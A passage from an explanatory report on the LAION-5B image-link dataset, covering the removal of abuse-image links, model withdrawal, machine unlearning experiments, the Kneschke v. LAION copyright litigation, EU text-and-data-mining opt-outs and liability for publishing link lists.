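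LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as leading to private information about children. LAION says it could confirm only some of these but deleted them all to be safe. Human Rights Watch called this proof that a list-maker can remove children's data, though the removal was possible only because the group's researchers had found the links by hand.

Users of the new version have to share their contact details, state their affiliation and accept conditions. This gives LAION a partial register of users, which it lacked in 2022.

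The old dataset's address at Hugging Face now leads to the cleaned version. As a result, LAION's page there lists Idefics, a Hugging Face model, among those trained on the cleaned list. Hugging Face released Idefics in August 2023, a year before the cleaned list existed, so anyone who relied on the page to check the model's training data would get the wrong answer.

### Who cleaned the copies

When LAION withdrew the list, it asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected links. Hardly anyone outside the child protection organisations had the hashes needed to remove the links, so for eight months most holders had to delete the whole list or keep the illegal links.

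LAION offered holders a simpler method with the cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B. They compare their rows with it and delete any it no longer contains. They aren't told why any particular row was removed. To keep the comparison from exposing the illegal links, LAION hid them among tens of millions of other deleted rows. Roughly one in 29,000 of the deleted rows is an illegal link.

Holders may lose more data with this method than LAION suggests. LAION describes the difference between the lists as a few dozen million rows. But it also gives Re-LAION-5B's total as 5,526,641,167 rows, about 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion, and doesn't explain the gap in its announcement. A holder might lose 5 percent of the data instead of 1 or 3 percent. The method also works only for holders who kept the addresses or hashes along with the pictures, because those who kept just pictures and captions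 have nothing to compare.

Nobody seems to have published an account of applying it to an older derived dataset. That is weak evidence that nobody did, since a company could clean its data without announcing it. New projects have switched to the cleaned list. Re-LAION-Caption 19M was built from it in 2025, and Bohacek and colleagues used it because LAION no longer offers the original.

Older derived datasets are harder to follow. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, developers widely use LAION-Aesthetics to train and fine-tune image models. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* gives the example of PLIP, a model for medical images of tissue that was trained partly on 32,000 pictures from LAION-5B. It warns that PLIP's developers had not rigorously screened these for abuse images. The risk in this case is tiny. If the 32,000 had been a random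 sample, the expected number of LAION's 2,236 removed links among them would be

32,000 × 2,236 / 5,850,000,000 ≈ 0.012

or about a 1 in 80 chance of even one, and pictures of tissue samples aren't a random sample. The same calculation for a derived dataset of a billion rows gives about 380. Large general collections therefore have the most to gain from the comparison.

The same work names three datasets of pictures of people that raised concerns about privacy and consent, among them Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M. It notes that by-products remain online even where the makers withdrew the data.

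Some researchers replaced LAION with other lists during the eight months. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024), which had used LAION's data, says that its team chose another web-scale list of links for further work, confident that it raised no ethical or legal concerns. The team may have been right, but a list can also have a clean reputation because nobody has searched it as Thiel searched LAION-5B. The old version of LAION-5B was still available as torrents, so the withdrawal ended the official supply and led cautious users to go elsewhere, but anyone who wanted the uncleaned list could still get it.

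### Withdrawing a model

Deleting the photograph from the trainer's own storage keeps it out of the next model but doesn't change the one already trained. Human Rights Watch said that models trained on the earlier list "cannot forget the now removed images". The Stanford report had therefore recommended that developers retire models trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them "where feasible", according to *PetaPixel's Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

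The main target was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Stanford had called the most popular model for making explicit images. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes the model as Runway's work, with funding from Stability AI. It stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page until 29 August 2024, more than eight months after the report and one day before LAION released its cleaned list.

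When Runway took the model down, it called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. It didn't mention abuse images. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. The timing suggests that his question hurried the removal, though Runway may already have planned it.

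When Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion v1.5, it removed only its own page. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a help thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user who wanted to fine-tune the model reported getting only an error message. Another user replied that Runway's page no longer existed and suggested a different Hugging Face page with the same content. Likewise, even if the company that trained on the singer's photograph took its model down, anybody who already had the weights could upload them again.

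People also deliberately re-upload removed models on a large scale. Payment companies pressured Civitai, a site for sharing image models, into banning models that recreate the likeness of real people. Users then put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to *404 Media's Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If platforms shared the hashes of files they had removed, they could recognise exact copies, just as LAION recognised abuse images, but changing any part of a file would defeat the check.

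### Removing a photograph's influence from the weights

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from suppression, which tries to stop a model from producing certain outputs. A filter that blocks pictures of the singer would suppress those outputs but leave the influence of her photograph in the model's weights.

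Nobody can find a photograph in a model's weights and delete it, because training doesn't store each picture separately. The certain method is to train a new model without the photograph. This would cost about $600,000 for a model like Stable Diffusion, so no company will do it for one request. But a company could collect requests and act on them together, as Bogen and colleagues suggest. With a thousand requests in a year, one retraining would cost $600 per request. The company would also need to have kept its other training pictures, since many of the links would no longer work.

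Some methods organise the training in advance so that only part of it has to be repeated, with the same guarantee as repeating all of it. Others adjust the existing weights and offer a proof, under certain assumptions, that the result resembles a retrained model. Bogen and colleagues say that researchers developed nearly all of the second kind for models that sort things into categories, and that these methods don't carry over directly to image generators.

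Even complete retraining controls only what a model learns from. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man, which might still draw something like him. This would hardly matter to the singer, because a model that was never trained on pictures of her is unlikely to produce her face, but it matters much more for abuse images. Thiel noted that a model can combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children, so removing the abuse images from the training data wouldn't remove that ability.

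Researchers also distinguish between unlearning a concept, such as nudity, and unlearning a single picture. The singer would ask for the second, which *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) connects with the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve methods for removing nudity and found significant trade-offs between erasing the concept and preserving the quality of the model's pictures.

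Erased concepts can also return when a model is fine-tuned on other subjects. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes earlier experiments in which George and colleagues fine-tuned models after a concept had been erased, starting with subjects close to that concept and moving further away. The erased content returned with every erasure method they examined. Someone fine-tuning a model could therefore undo a removal without intending to or noticing.

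Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, found that single pictures can return even without fine-tuning. They imitated a company that receives one deletion request after another. If θ stands for the model's weights, a for the picture to be deleted, R for a set of training pictures to be kept and U for the unlearning method, each request changes the weights like this:

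θᵢ = U(θᵢ₋₁; aᵢ, R)

After each step, the researchers had the model try to reconstruct the deleted picture and scored the result's similarity to the original. A score below 0.7 counted as forgotten. They scored every deleted picture again after the last request. The model in the main experiment generated faces, and the 300 deleted pictures were 1 percent of its training data.

| Method | Forgotten after all 50 requests | Forgotten after all 300 requests | Forgotten at first but back after 300 |
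|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 98.0% | 91.7% | 7.9% |
| FU | 99.3% | 80.9% | 19.1% |
| Prompt-Free | 77.3% | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| EraseDiff | 86.7% | 45.4% | 53.9% |
| ReTrack | 92.0% | 43.1% | 49.8% |
| LASTING (new) | 100.0% | 96.8% | 3.1% |

With three of the five older methods, about half the pictures the model had at first forgotten were back by the end, though nobody had shown them to the model again. The later deletions had changed the weights in ways that happened to restore them.

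Kim and colleagues found that a deleted image was more likely to return if the model could still easily remove noise from a near-copy of it. Their method, LASTING, searches for the near-copy that the model denoises best and aims the deletion at that instead of at the original.

The methods ranked differently in a second experiment, on 30 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorised. ReTrack, the worst on faces after 300 requests, was the best here, so a company that chose its method from the face experiment would not have chosen the best one for Stable Diffusion. ReTrack kept 93.3 percent forgotten, LASTING kept 88.3 percent, and the other four kept between 62 and 82 percent.

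These tests also may not help the singer. They measure whether a model can still reproduce a picture, and a large model can't reproduce most of its training pictures anyway, so her photograph would probably pass even if nobody had removed it. The alternative is a membership test, which checks whether a picture was in the training data, but it barely works on a model as large as Stable Diffusion. Both the company and the singer would find it hard to prove whether the photograph's influence had been removed.

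The formula takes the picture a and the other training pictures R as inputs, so a trainer who first deletes the stored photograph, as she asked, can no longer unlearn it unless she supplies a copy. The trainer should run the unlearning before deleting the file. Somebody who has only downloaded the weights can't run it, because they have neither the photograph nor the rest of the training data. If the trainer publishes a corrected model, it helps the singer only with people who switch to it, because the old weights keep working.

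## Copying images to build the list, and a website's right to refuse

No one can reliably remove a photograph from a trained model, so the photograph owner's best chance of keeping it out is before training, when someone copies the file. With a link dataset, copying happens at least twice, when the list-maker checks the pictures against their captions and when a trainer downloads them. A German lawsuit over a single stock photograph is testing whether LAION's copying was lawful and whether a website could have forbidden it.

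### One photograph, downloaded in 2021

The photographer, Robert Kneschke, got an invoice from LAION's lawyers after he asked LAION to remove his pictures. He sold the photograph through an agency that displayed a preview on its website. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a press release by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, LAION took the preview's address from an existing American dataset, Common Crawl's. LAION downloaded the file in the second half of 2021, compared the picture with its caption, and added the address and caption to its own list.

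The agency's terms of use forbade this. *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS, quotes the ban on using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the website or its content. The terms gave downloading and scraping as examples.

LAION copied the photograph onto its own machine when it downloaded the file, and German copyright law gives the author control over copies "whether temporary or permanent". It then published a row with an address and a caption but no copy of the photograph. Different rules decide whether a list-maker is liable for such links. Kneschke sued only over the download. He asked for an injunction that would forbid LAION to copy the photograph again but wouldn't affect any model.

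The courts have agreed that the download was copying, even though LAION didn't keep the file. The Hamburg Regional Court, which heard the case first, also refused to apply the exception for temporary copies in Section 44a of the Copyright Act. That exception covers fleeting or incidental copies that form an essential part of a technical process, such as those a browser makes to display a page. LAION had downloaded the files deliberately to analyse them, so it needed one of the exceptions for text and data mining.

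### Sections 44b and 60d

German law defines text and data mining as the automated analysis of digital works to obtain information, in particular about patterns, trends and correlations. Two sections of the Copyright Act allow copying for this purpose. Both implement the EU's 2019 copyright directive and took effect in June 2021, months before LAION began downloading.

Section 44b, which corresponds to Article 4 of the directive, lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for mining unless the rights holder has reserved the right to mine them. For online works, this reservation (the opt-out) is effective only if it is machine-readable. Whoever makes the copies must delete them once the mining no longer requires them. This rule is hard to reconcile with the advice that trainers keep the files for later audits, though it doesn't prevent anyone from keeping the files' hashes.

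Section 60d, which corresponds to Article 3, is for research organisations that pursue non-commercial purposes. Rights holders can't opt out of it. Neither section entitles the author to payment, and the appeal court told Kneschke that this was the legislature's decision, as heise's *AI Training* reports.

### Why Kneschke lost twice in Hamburg

The Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024, relying on Section 60d alone. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the court leaned towards rejecting Section 44b because it thought the agency's ban was probably a valid opt-out. The court thought it contradictory to let developers build ever better text-reading models under Section 44b without expecting them to use such models to read a website's terms.

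EU law permits exceptions to copyright only in special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of the work nor unreasonably harm its author. Kneschke had also argued more broadly that generative AI fails this three-step test because it can replace authors or compete with them for free. His argument appears in the judgment published by Dalloz Actualité (2024), a French legal news service.

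He appealed, and on 10 December 2025 Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed the appeal. It went further than the first court by holding that both exceptions protected LAION. The court summarised its reasons in *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), and CEPIC's text adds detail.

The court first found that the photograph was lawfully accessible under Section 44b, because anyone could open the preview on the agency's website. It then found that comparing the picture with its description was data mining, because whether the two match counts as information under the law. The court did not need to decide whether training an AI model is also mining, because LAION had not used this copy to train one.

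The court then agreed with Kneschke on two points about the opt-out. The agency's reservation counted as his because the agency marketed his photograph, and the wording was broad enough to cover text and data mining without mentioning it. But the ban was in ordinary English, and the court held that Kneschke had not shown that machines could read it when LAION downloaded the picture in the second half of 2021. LAION's software could evidently match a picture to a caption, but the court said this did not mean, in heise's translation, "that it was possible to evaluate extensive terms of use".

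This puts a heavy burden on the photographer, who has to prove what software could do in a particular half-year, but the court's view fits the purpose of the rule. The legislature asked for machine-readable reservations because a person can't read the terms of the millions of websites a program visits. A simple search for words such as "scraping" and "bots" would have found this ban in 2021, but only if LAION's software had first found the page with the terms, and it requested only the picture.

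Bans written in ordinary language are common. Lee and colleagues found that 60 percent of the entries from CommonPool's 50 largest domains came from websites whose terms prohibit scraping. Under the appeal court's approach, a ban that appeared only in such terms had no effect on anyone who collected the pictures in 2021.

The opt-out made no difference under Section 60d. The court regarded LAION as a research organisation and creating the dataset as applied research, since it was a methodical and verifiable step towards later knowledge. Companies could use the list too, but the court regarded that as part of LAION's open-source approach. An organisation loses the exception only if a private company has a decisive influence on it. Stability AI and Hugging Face had sponsored LAION-5B, but the court saw no such influence. The three-step test didn't change the result either.

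Either exception would have been enough on its own, so LAION would still have won under Section 60d even if the agency had published a valid machine-readable opt-out in 2021. On this reading, a website can't use an opt-out to keep its pictures off a list made by a non-commercial research organisation. The opt-out can take effect only later, when a company downloads the pictures from the list, because that download makes a new copy and a commercial trainer can't rely on Section 60d to make it.

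### The Federal Court of Justice

Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a copy. He stressed that the case was only about making the dataset, so it didn't matter whether anyone had later trained a model with it.

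Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION hadn't been data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION's software had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called this comparison a textbook example of data mining, because it produced the information that a picture and its text matched.

The wording of Section 44b of the German law favours LAION because it refers to analysing "one or more" works. The EU directive doesn't contain these words. It refers to techniques for analysing "text and data in digital form", which leaves Kneschke's lawyer some room to argue otherwise. German courts have to interpret the section in line with the directive, so the dispute is about EU law, and only the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg can settle it. Koch said the Federal Court would have to refer any open questions to that court.

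A referral looks likely. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported six days after the hearing that the Federal Court was poised to send the case to Luxembourg, with questions about mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception. The headline of Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (23 November 2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the decision date. If the court refers the case that day, Kneschke won't get a judgment until Luxembourg answers.

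If the EU Court handles Kneschke's case at the pace of its first case on generative AI, the court's adviser would give an opinion in the summer of 2028, nearly seven years after LAION downloaded the photograph. A Hungarian court referred that first case in April 2025. The adviser gave an opinion 19 months later, in November 2026, and the judges have only begun their deliberations.

### Szpunar's opinion on mining and opt-outs

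In the Hungarian case, *Like Company v Google*, a company that runs news websites says that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and repeated them in the chatbot's answers. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The company relies on a separate right that the 2019 directive gives to press publishers and, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, doesn't claim copyright in the articles. The case still matters for photographs, because Article 4 of the directive limits both rights on the same terms.

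On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, advised them not to answer the questions about training. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles, and the publishers' right covers only "online use" of them, which doesn't include training. Szpunar answered the questions anyway for completeness, but warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that his views on such hypothetical matters are partly provisional.

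Szpunar answered that Article 4 generally permits copying protected works to train a language model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes two limits he set. Trainers need lawful access, so they may not collect from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or bypass technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar named robots.txt as a common method, along with Google-Extended, which websites can list in robots.txt to refuse Google's AI uses while staying in its search results. Even a reservation in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

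| | Hamburg Regional Court, 2024 | Hamburg appeal court, 2025 | Szpunar, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying at issue | A photograph, to compare it with its caption | The same | Text, to train a language model |
| General exception (Section 44b, Article 4) | Left open, with doubts | Applies | Applies as a rule |
| Research exception (Section 60d, Article 3) | Applies | Applies | Not at issue |
| Ban in ordinary language | Probably a valid opt-out | Not valid for a download in 2021 | Can be valid if current crawlers reliably understand it |
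| Status | Upheld on appeal | Under review by the Federal Court | Advice to the EU Court |

The appeal court dealt with making the list and left training open, while Szpunar dealt with training. Together, their views would cover most of the steps from a web page to a model. According to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*, the Budapest Court of Appeal has taken a similar view of the collecting, treating large-scale scraping and indexing of websites as mining under Article 4.

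The appeal court and Szpunar seem to disagree about bans written in ordinary language, but they may only be considering different dates. The court asked what software could read in 2021, while Szpunar refers to today's crawlers. Language models can now read terms of use easily. On this view, a ban that had no legal effect in 2021 could have gained it since, even if the owner never changed the wording. Nobody can say exactly when that happened, which is a poor basis for a rule that trainers and website owners have to follow.

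Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, interprets the LAION judgment more strictly. In its reading, a reservation is machine-readable only if an automated process can detect it and act on it without human interpretation, and signals that require understanding language aren't reliable at scale. According to Mondaq's article, two earlier judgments differed on the same question. A court in Amsterdam treated the opt-out as a signal for machines, while the Regional Court in Hamburg accepted a declaration that people could read.

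Szpunar's more generous view would help websites against crawlers, which visit pages and could follow a link to the terms. It would help much less with pictures in a link dataset, because each row gives only the picture's address, so even a program that could read the terms would not have their location.

The condition of lawful access is also harder to apply to a list of links. A trainer could remove well-known pirate domains from LAION-5B, because every row contains a web address. But an ordinary blog that copied a photograph without permission isn't an obviously illegal source, and nothing in the row shows that the photograph was copied. Even if Kneschke put a perfect opt-out on his own website, a trainer could still download his photograph from the blog without encountering the opt-out.

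Szpunar also rejected the three-step argument against the exception, and critics have attacked the economics behind his reasoning. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, and Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. Photographers whose pictures are linked in a dataset are in a weaker position than publishers. To charge for a licence, they have to know who is downloading their pictures and be able to stop them, and the usual tools for building models from lists make both difficult.

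### What a source site can do

The oldest signal is robots.txt, which can address all automated visitors or only those with a certain name. According to a presentation by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, 2025), which develops web standards, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. They also commit to identifying and complying with other appropriate machine-readable signals.

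Websites can signal refusal in several ways, which is part of the problem. A website can put a tag in a page's code or send a header, which is a line of information that accompanies a file. The artists' platform DeviantArt introduced the "noai" and "noimageai" tags in November 2022. A W3C group has developed a protocol for reserving rights over text and data mining, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, another standards body, is drafting a vocabulary of AI preferences for robots.txt. The W3C presentation, from November 2025, still treated the relationship between the two as an open question. Creative Commons complained in *Key Issues* (2026), an October 2026 submission to the European Commission, that there was no agreed standard and that AI developers didn't respect existing tools such as robots.txt.

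Twelve days later, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft pledged to support one shared entry in robots.txt that refuses AI training, as Moon (2026) reported on 31 October in *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*. Until then, a website had to use each company's own method to refuse. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains that the entry governs how a company uses the content but doesn't stop its bots from visiting.

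The companies are treating the signal differently, according to Southern (2026), in *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. Google will also apply it to Gemini's grounding, in which the chatbot looks up web pages to answer a question. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop accepting two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as a refusal. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, warns that websites relying on those tags will lose their Microsoft opt-out that day unless they switch. An owner who chose the right method in 2024 can therefore lose that protection in 2027.

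Support for the signal is voluntary, and the companies have promised different start dates. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, notes that publishers still depend on each company to honour it. The signal may have more effect in the EU, because Szpunar would accept robots.txt as a valid opt-out under Article 4. A company that ignored such an entry could then lose the protection of the exception, regardless of what it had promised.

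### Why these signals fail with link datasets

Opt-outs work best when the company that trains the model also collects the data. Its crawler reads robots.txt, visits the page and records the owner's wishes along with the content. A link dataset separates these steps, often by years.

LAION finished downloading the pictures for LAION-5B in January 2022, ten months before DeviantArt introduced its opt-out tags. Even artists who added the tags immediately were too late to affect the list, which has no column for recording a refusal. LAION published Re-LAION-5B in 2024 but made it by deleting rows from the old list, so its publication date is not evidence of how recent the owners' consent is.

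An opt-out that a website adds after the list was built can still have legal effect. The appeal court judged the agency's ban as of the time of the download, and the same reasoning should apply to a company training a model. A company that downloads a photograph in 2026 makes a new copy in 2026, so it should have to respect any machine-readable opt-out the website has by then, even if the list dates from 2022. No court has decided this for a link dataset, and an opt-out doesn't cover copies that trainers made before it existed.

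In practice, the trainer's software has to look for the reservation, and the most common program, img2dataset, looks only at the header sent with each picture. It discards the file if the header contains "noai", "noimageai", "noindex" or "noimageindex", unless the user has turned this default off. If the header names a particular bot, the program follows the refusal only if the user has given it that name, and by default it has none.

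The default protects a website only if its owner can control the headers. Someone with their own server can add a header for all their pictures in a few minutes. The owner of a blog on a free service usually can't, and neither can a photographer whose pictures are on the servers of an agency or a content delivery network. Robots.txt has the same problem, because each file applies only to the domain it is on. If the choir from the earlier example added the new shared entry to its own website, the entry would not cover photographs that its web host stores under a different domain.

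The program also conceals who is visiting. Every web request includes a user agent, a line of text that identifies the visiting software. The img2dataset requests that Carlini and colleagues logged gave this as Firefox 72, a browser from January 2020, running on Linux. Users can add a name and a link to the program's page, but this option is also off by default.

A website owner who checks the server's records therefore sees what look like visits from a slightly outdated browser. A robots.txt rule that names AI crawlers has no effect, and neither does a filter that blocks bots by name. An owner who knows this can block that exact line of text, but doing so may also turn away a few real visitors, and a trainer can change the line just as easily.

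| What the owner does | What happens when a trainer uses img2dataset with its default settings |
|---|---|
| Adds a rule to robots.txt, including the shared training signal | The program doesn't request robots.txt and downloads the picture |
| Puts a "noai" tag in the code of the page | The program doesn't load the page and downloads the picture |
| Sends a "noai" header with the picture | The program discards the picture |
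| Forbids scraping in the terms of use | The program doesn't load the terms and downloads the picture |
| Blocks known AI bots by name | The program passes as Firefox and downloads the picture |
| Puts the picture behind a login | The download fails |
| Moves the picture to a new address | The download fails |

Checking robots.txt would take little time. LAION-400M spans 5.6 million domains, and each has at most one such file. At the 9,500 downloads a second that ten machines achieved with LAION-5B, a trainer could fetch them all in about ten minutes, or perhaps a few hours with slow and dead websites included. The burden of downloading these files can therefore hardly be among the practical reasons that a CommonPool developer gave for skipping the check.

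The code of practice may not close the gap, because its commitment refers to the signatories' web crawlers. A crawler finds pages by following links, while other programs simply work through a finished list of addresses, so a company could argue that the commitment doesn't apply to such a program. That argument is weak for anyone relying on the EU exception, since a rights holder's reservation under Article 4 applies to all copying for mining, whatever software the copier uses.

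### Blocking, moving and registering

Website owners who don't want to depend on the trainer's goodwill can set their servers to refuse download requests. Such refusals already cause more failed DataComp downloads than missing files do. Servers can limit how many files a visitor requests in a given time, block addresses that belong to data centres, or require a login. Each measure also inconveniences some legitimate visitors. Request limits are much less effective if the trainer shuffles the list, as LAION did to avoid overloading websites, and shuffling makes a bulk download harder to notice.

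Blocking may also change the legal position. In the part of his opinion about chatbots, Szpunar considered it unlawful to access an article by circumventing effective technical measures, such as a paywall, that restrict access or scraping. A trainer whose program gets past a bot filter by identifying itself as Firefox might be doing that. The trainer could reply that a filter that relies on whatever name a visitor gives is not an effective measure. No court seems to have ruled on this for img2dataset.

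The easiest method that works on old lists is to rename the files. If the agency had moved Kneschke's preview to a new address and updated its own page, visitors would not have noticed, but the link in every old list would have led to an error. Common Crawl's next snapshot may contain the new address, but the owner can have a current opt-out in place by then. Renaming loses some search traffic, breaks other people's links, and doesn't affect copies on other websites.

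Creative Commons proposes a public, EU-wide registry of opt-outs, together with a technical standard. This would suit link datasets better than any signal on a website, because a list-maker or trainer could check millions of addresses against the registry before downloading any pictures. People who can't edit their server's headers could use it too. It could also record the date of each refusal, so photographers wouldn't have to argue about what a program was able to read in 2021. The registry would still need a way to recognise copies at other addresses, perhaps with perceptual hashes, and somebody would have to verify that the person registering a picture owns it.

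In the same submission, Creative Commons asks the EU to let researchers share the datasets they have mined so that others can reproduce their work. If the EU agreed, a research organisation such as LAION might be able to give other researchers the pictures themselves. Deleting a picture or blocking its address would then not stop those researchers from using their copies, and the photographer would have no right to opt out under Article 3.

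## Liability for publishing and hosting a list of links

Kneschke sued LAION for downloading his photograph, so the courts did not have to decide whether LAION could publish the dataset entry that links to it. Judges have decided many cases about links, but these concern news sites, search engines and file sharing, where a person clicks on a link. With LAION-5B, a program takes the addresses from a file and requests the pictures in bulk, usually without LAION knowing.

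### Links and copyright in the EU

Authors in the EU have the exclusive right to communicate their works to the public, which includes putting them online. The EU Court of Justice first applied this right to links in *Svensson v Retriever* (2014). Retriever, a Swedish company, gave its customers links to articles on a newspaper's open website without asking the journalists who wrote them. According to the Court's press release, a clickable link is an act of communication because it lets people reach the work, even if they never do. But a link needs the author's permission only if it reaches a "new public", meaning people the author did not have in mind when agreeing to the first publication. Anyone could already read the articles on the newspaper's site, so Retriever's customers were not a new public.

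By this reasoning, it hardly matters that programs follow the links in a dataset, because the opportunity for access is enough. The "new public" condition protects the list-maker. When a photographer puts a picture on an open website, the intended public includes every internet user, so listing the picture's address adds no one to it. That should cover the preview of Kneschke's photograph, which his agency displayed openly. The Court looked at who can reach a work, not at what they do with it, and it forbade member states to widen the right. This weakens the objection he could make that he had viewers in mind, not training programs.

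Other rows link to copies posted without permission. The Court dealt with such links in *GS Media BV v Sanoma Media Netherlands BV* (2016). In 2011 the Dutch website GeenStijl linked to leaked *Playboy* photographs on an Australian file-storage service before the magazine published them. The publisher asked GeenStijl's owner, GS Media, to remove the link and got no answer. When the storage service deleted the files, GeenStijl linked to a copy elsewhere.

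The Court's rule depends on whether the linker seeks profit. Someone who doesn't seek profit infringes copyright only if they knew, or ought to have known, that the work was online illegally, for example because the copyright holder had notified them. Someone who links for profit has to check that the work is online legally, and courts presume they knew it wasn't unless they can show otherwise. The Court was lenient towards people who don't seek profit because it can be hard to find out whether the copyright holder agreed, and because the content behind a link may change without the linker noticing. Both reasons are stronger for a list of billions of links.

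LAION should count as a non-profit linker. In Kneschke's case, the Hamburg Regional Court held that making a dataset to give away is non-commercial, even if companies later use it (Pesch, 2025, *The case of LAION*). The court was interpreting the German research exception, so its ruling doesn't settle what "profit" means for links, but it supports that view.

A company that publishes a list is in a much worse position, because it can't make the checks the Court expects. Spending one minute on each row of LAION-5B would take one employee more than 11,000 years without a break. Even then, the employee would often fail. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Schultz searched a subset of LAION's data for the word "copyright" and found many captions that were wrong or out of date. One lists McGill University as the copyright owner of an 1806 drawing of Napoleon, and another lists Ticketmaster as the owner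 of a famous album cover that belongs to the photographer.

### Two Hamburg rulings on Pinterest

German courts apply the presumption strictly. On 17 September 2026 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled on a company that had "pinned" a photograph to its page on Pinterest, a site where users collect pictures. The pin displayed the photograph and linked to a third party's page. The photographer had not put the picture on Pinterest, and had not allowed the magazine that used it to pass it on. The court treated the pin as a link. Because the company had acted for profit, the court presumed it knew the linked copy was unlawful, and granted all the photographer's claims, including an injunction and damages. Albrecht's *LG Hamburg* (2026) quotes the judgment at length. The same court had decided a similar case in 2020, which The IPKat's *German court* (2021) describes.

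Unlike a pin, a row in a dataset displays no image. The Hamburg judges mentioned that the photograph was visible on the company's page, but they based their ruling on *GS Media*, where readers had to follow a link to see the pictures. If a court applied the same reasoning to a company that published a copy of LAION-5B, the company would infringe copyright with every row that linked to an unauthorised copy, unless it could rebut the presumption that it knew the copy was unauthorised.

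A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result. Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar, wrote in TechnoLlama's *Photographer sues LAION for copyright infringement* that he did not see how a database of 5 billion links could be a communication to the public, since links infringe only in rare and very specific cases. Rosati's *GS Media and its implications for the construction of the right* found that the judgment introduced new ambiguities. Nobody has tested the judgment on anything close to a web-scale list.

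### When a photographer complains

A non-profit list-maker's liability depends more on notice than on motive. If a photographer tells LAION that a row leads to a pirated copy, LAION knows about that copy, and under *GS Media* the photographer can sue if LAION refuses to delete the row. The letter has to identify the unlawful copy, because a general demand to remove all of a photographer's pictures would include lawful links to the photographer's own website or agency.

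LAION argues that the EU and German exceptions for text and data mining permit any organisation to publish collections of links for research. This is a weak answer to a complaint about a link to a pirated copy. Open Future's *LAION vs Kneschke* (2024), which welcomes LAION's victory, points out that the research exception covers copying works but not making them available to others, although Slovenia, Bulgaria and a few other countries have adopted broader versions. In most of the EU, the exception therefore doesn't excuse a link that counts as communicating a work to the public. LAION's better defence is that most of its links don't communicate works to a new public.

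### Comparison with The Pirate Bay

A service can infringe copyright without storing any protected works. The Pirate Bay hosted no films or music, only small files, called torrents, that let users download works from one another's computers. In *Brein v Ziggo-XS4ALL* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that the site's operators themselves communicated the works to the public. They had indexed the torrents, sorted them into categories, checked that each was in the right one, deleted faulty files and filtered some content. The Court said that without the operators, sharing would have been impossible or at least more complicated.

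LAION also filtered and labelled its entries and ran a search page. Its list allows downloads that few people could otherwise manage, since hardly anyone can extract billions of image addresses from Common Crawl.

But the Court also relied on facts that don't apply to LAION. The Pirate Bay's operators announced that they wanted to make protected works available, encouraged users to copy them, and earned considerable advertising revenue. They must have known that a very large number of their torrents led to unauthorised copies. Nobody has measured what share of LAION-5B's links lead to unauthorised copies, and it may be substantial, since pictures spread so easily. Even so, a court would have to stretch the judgment to treat a free research dataset the same way.

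### Links that get round a barrier

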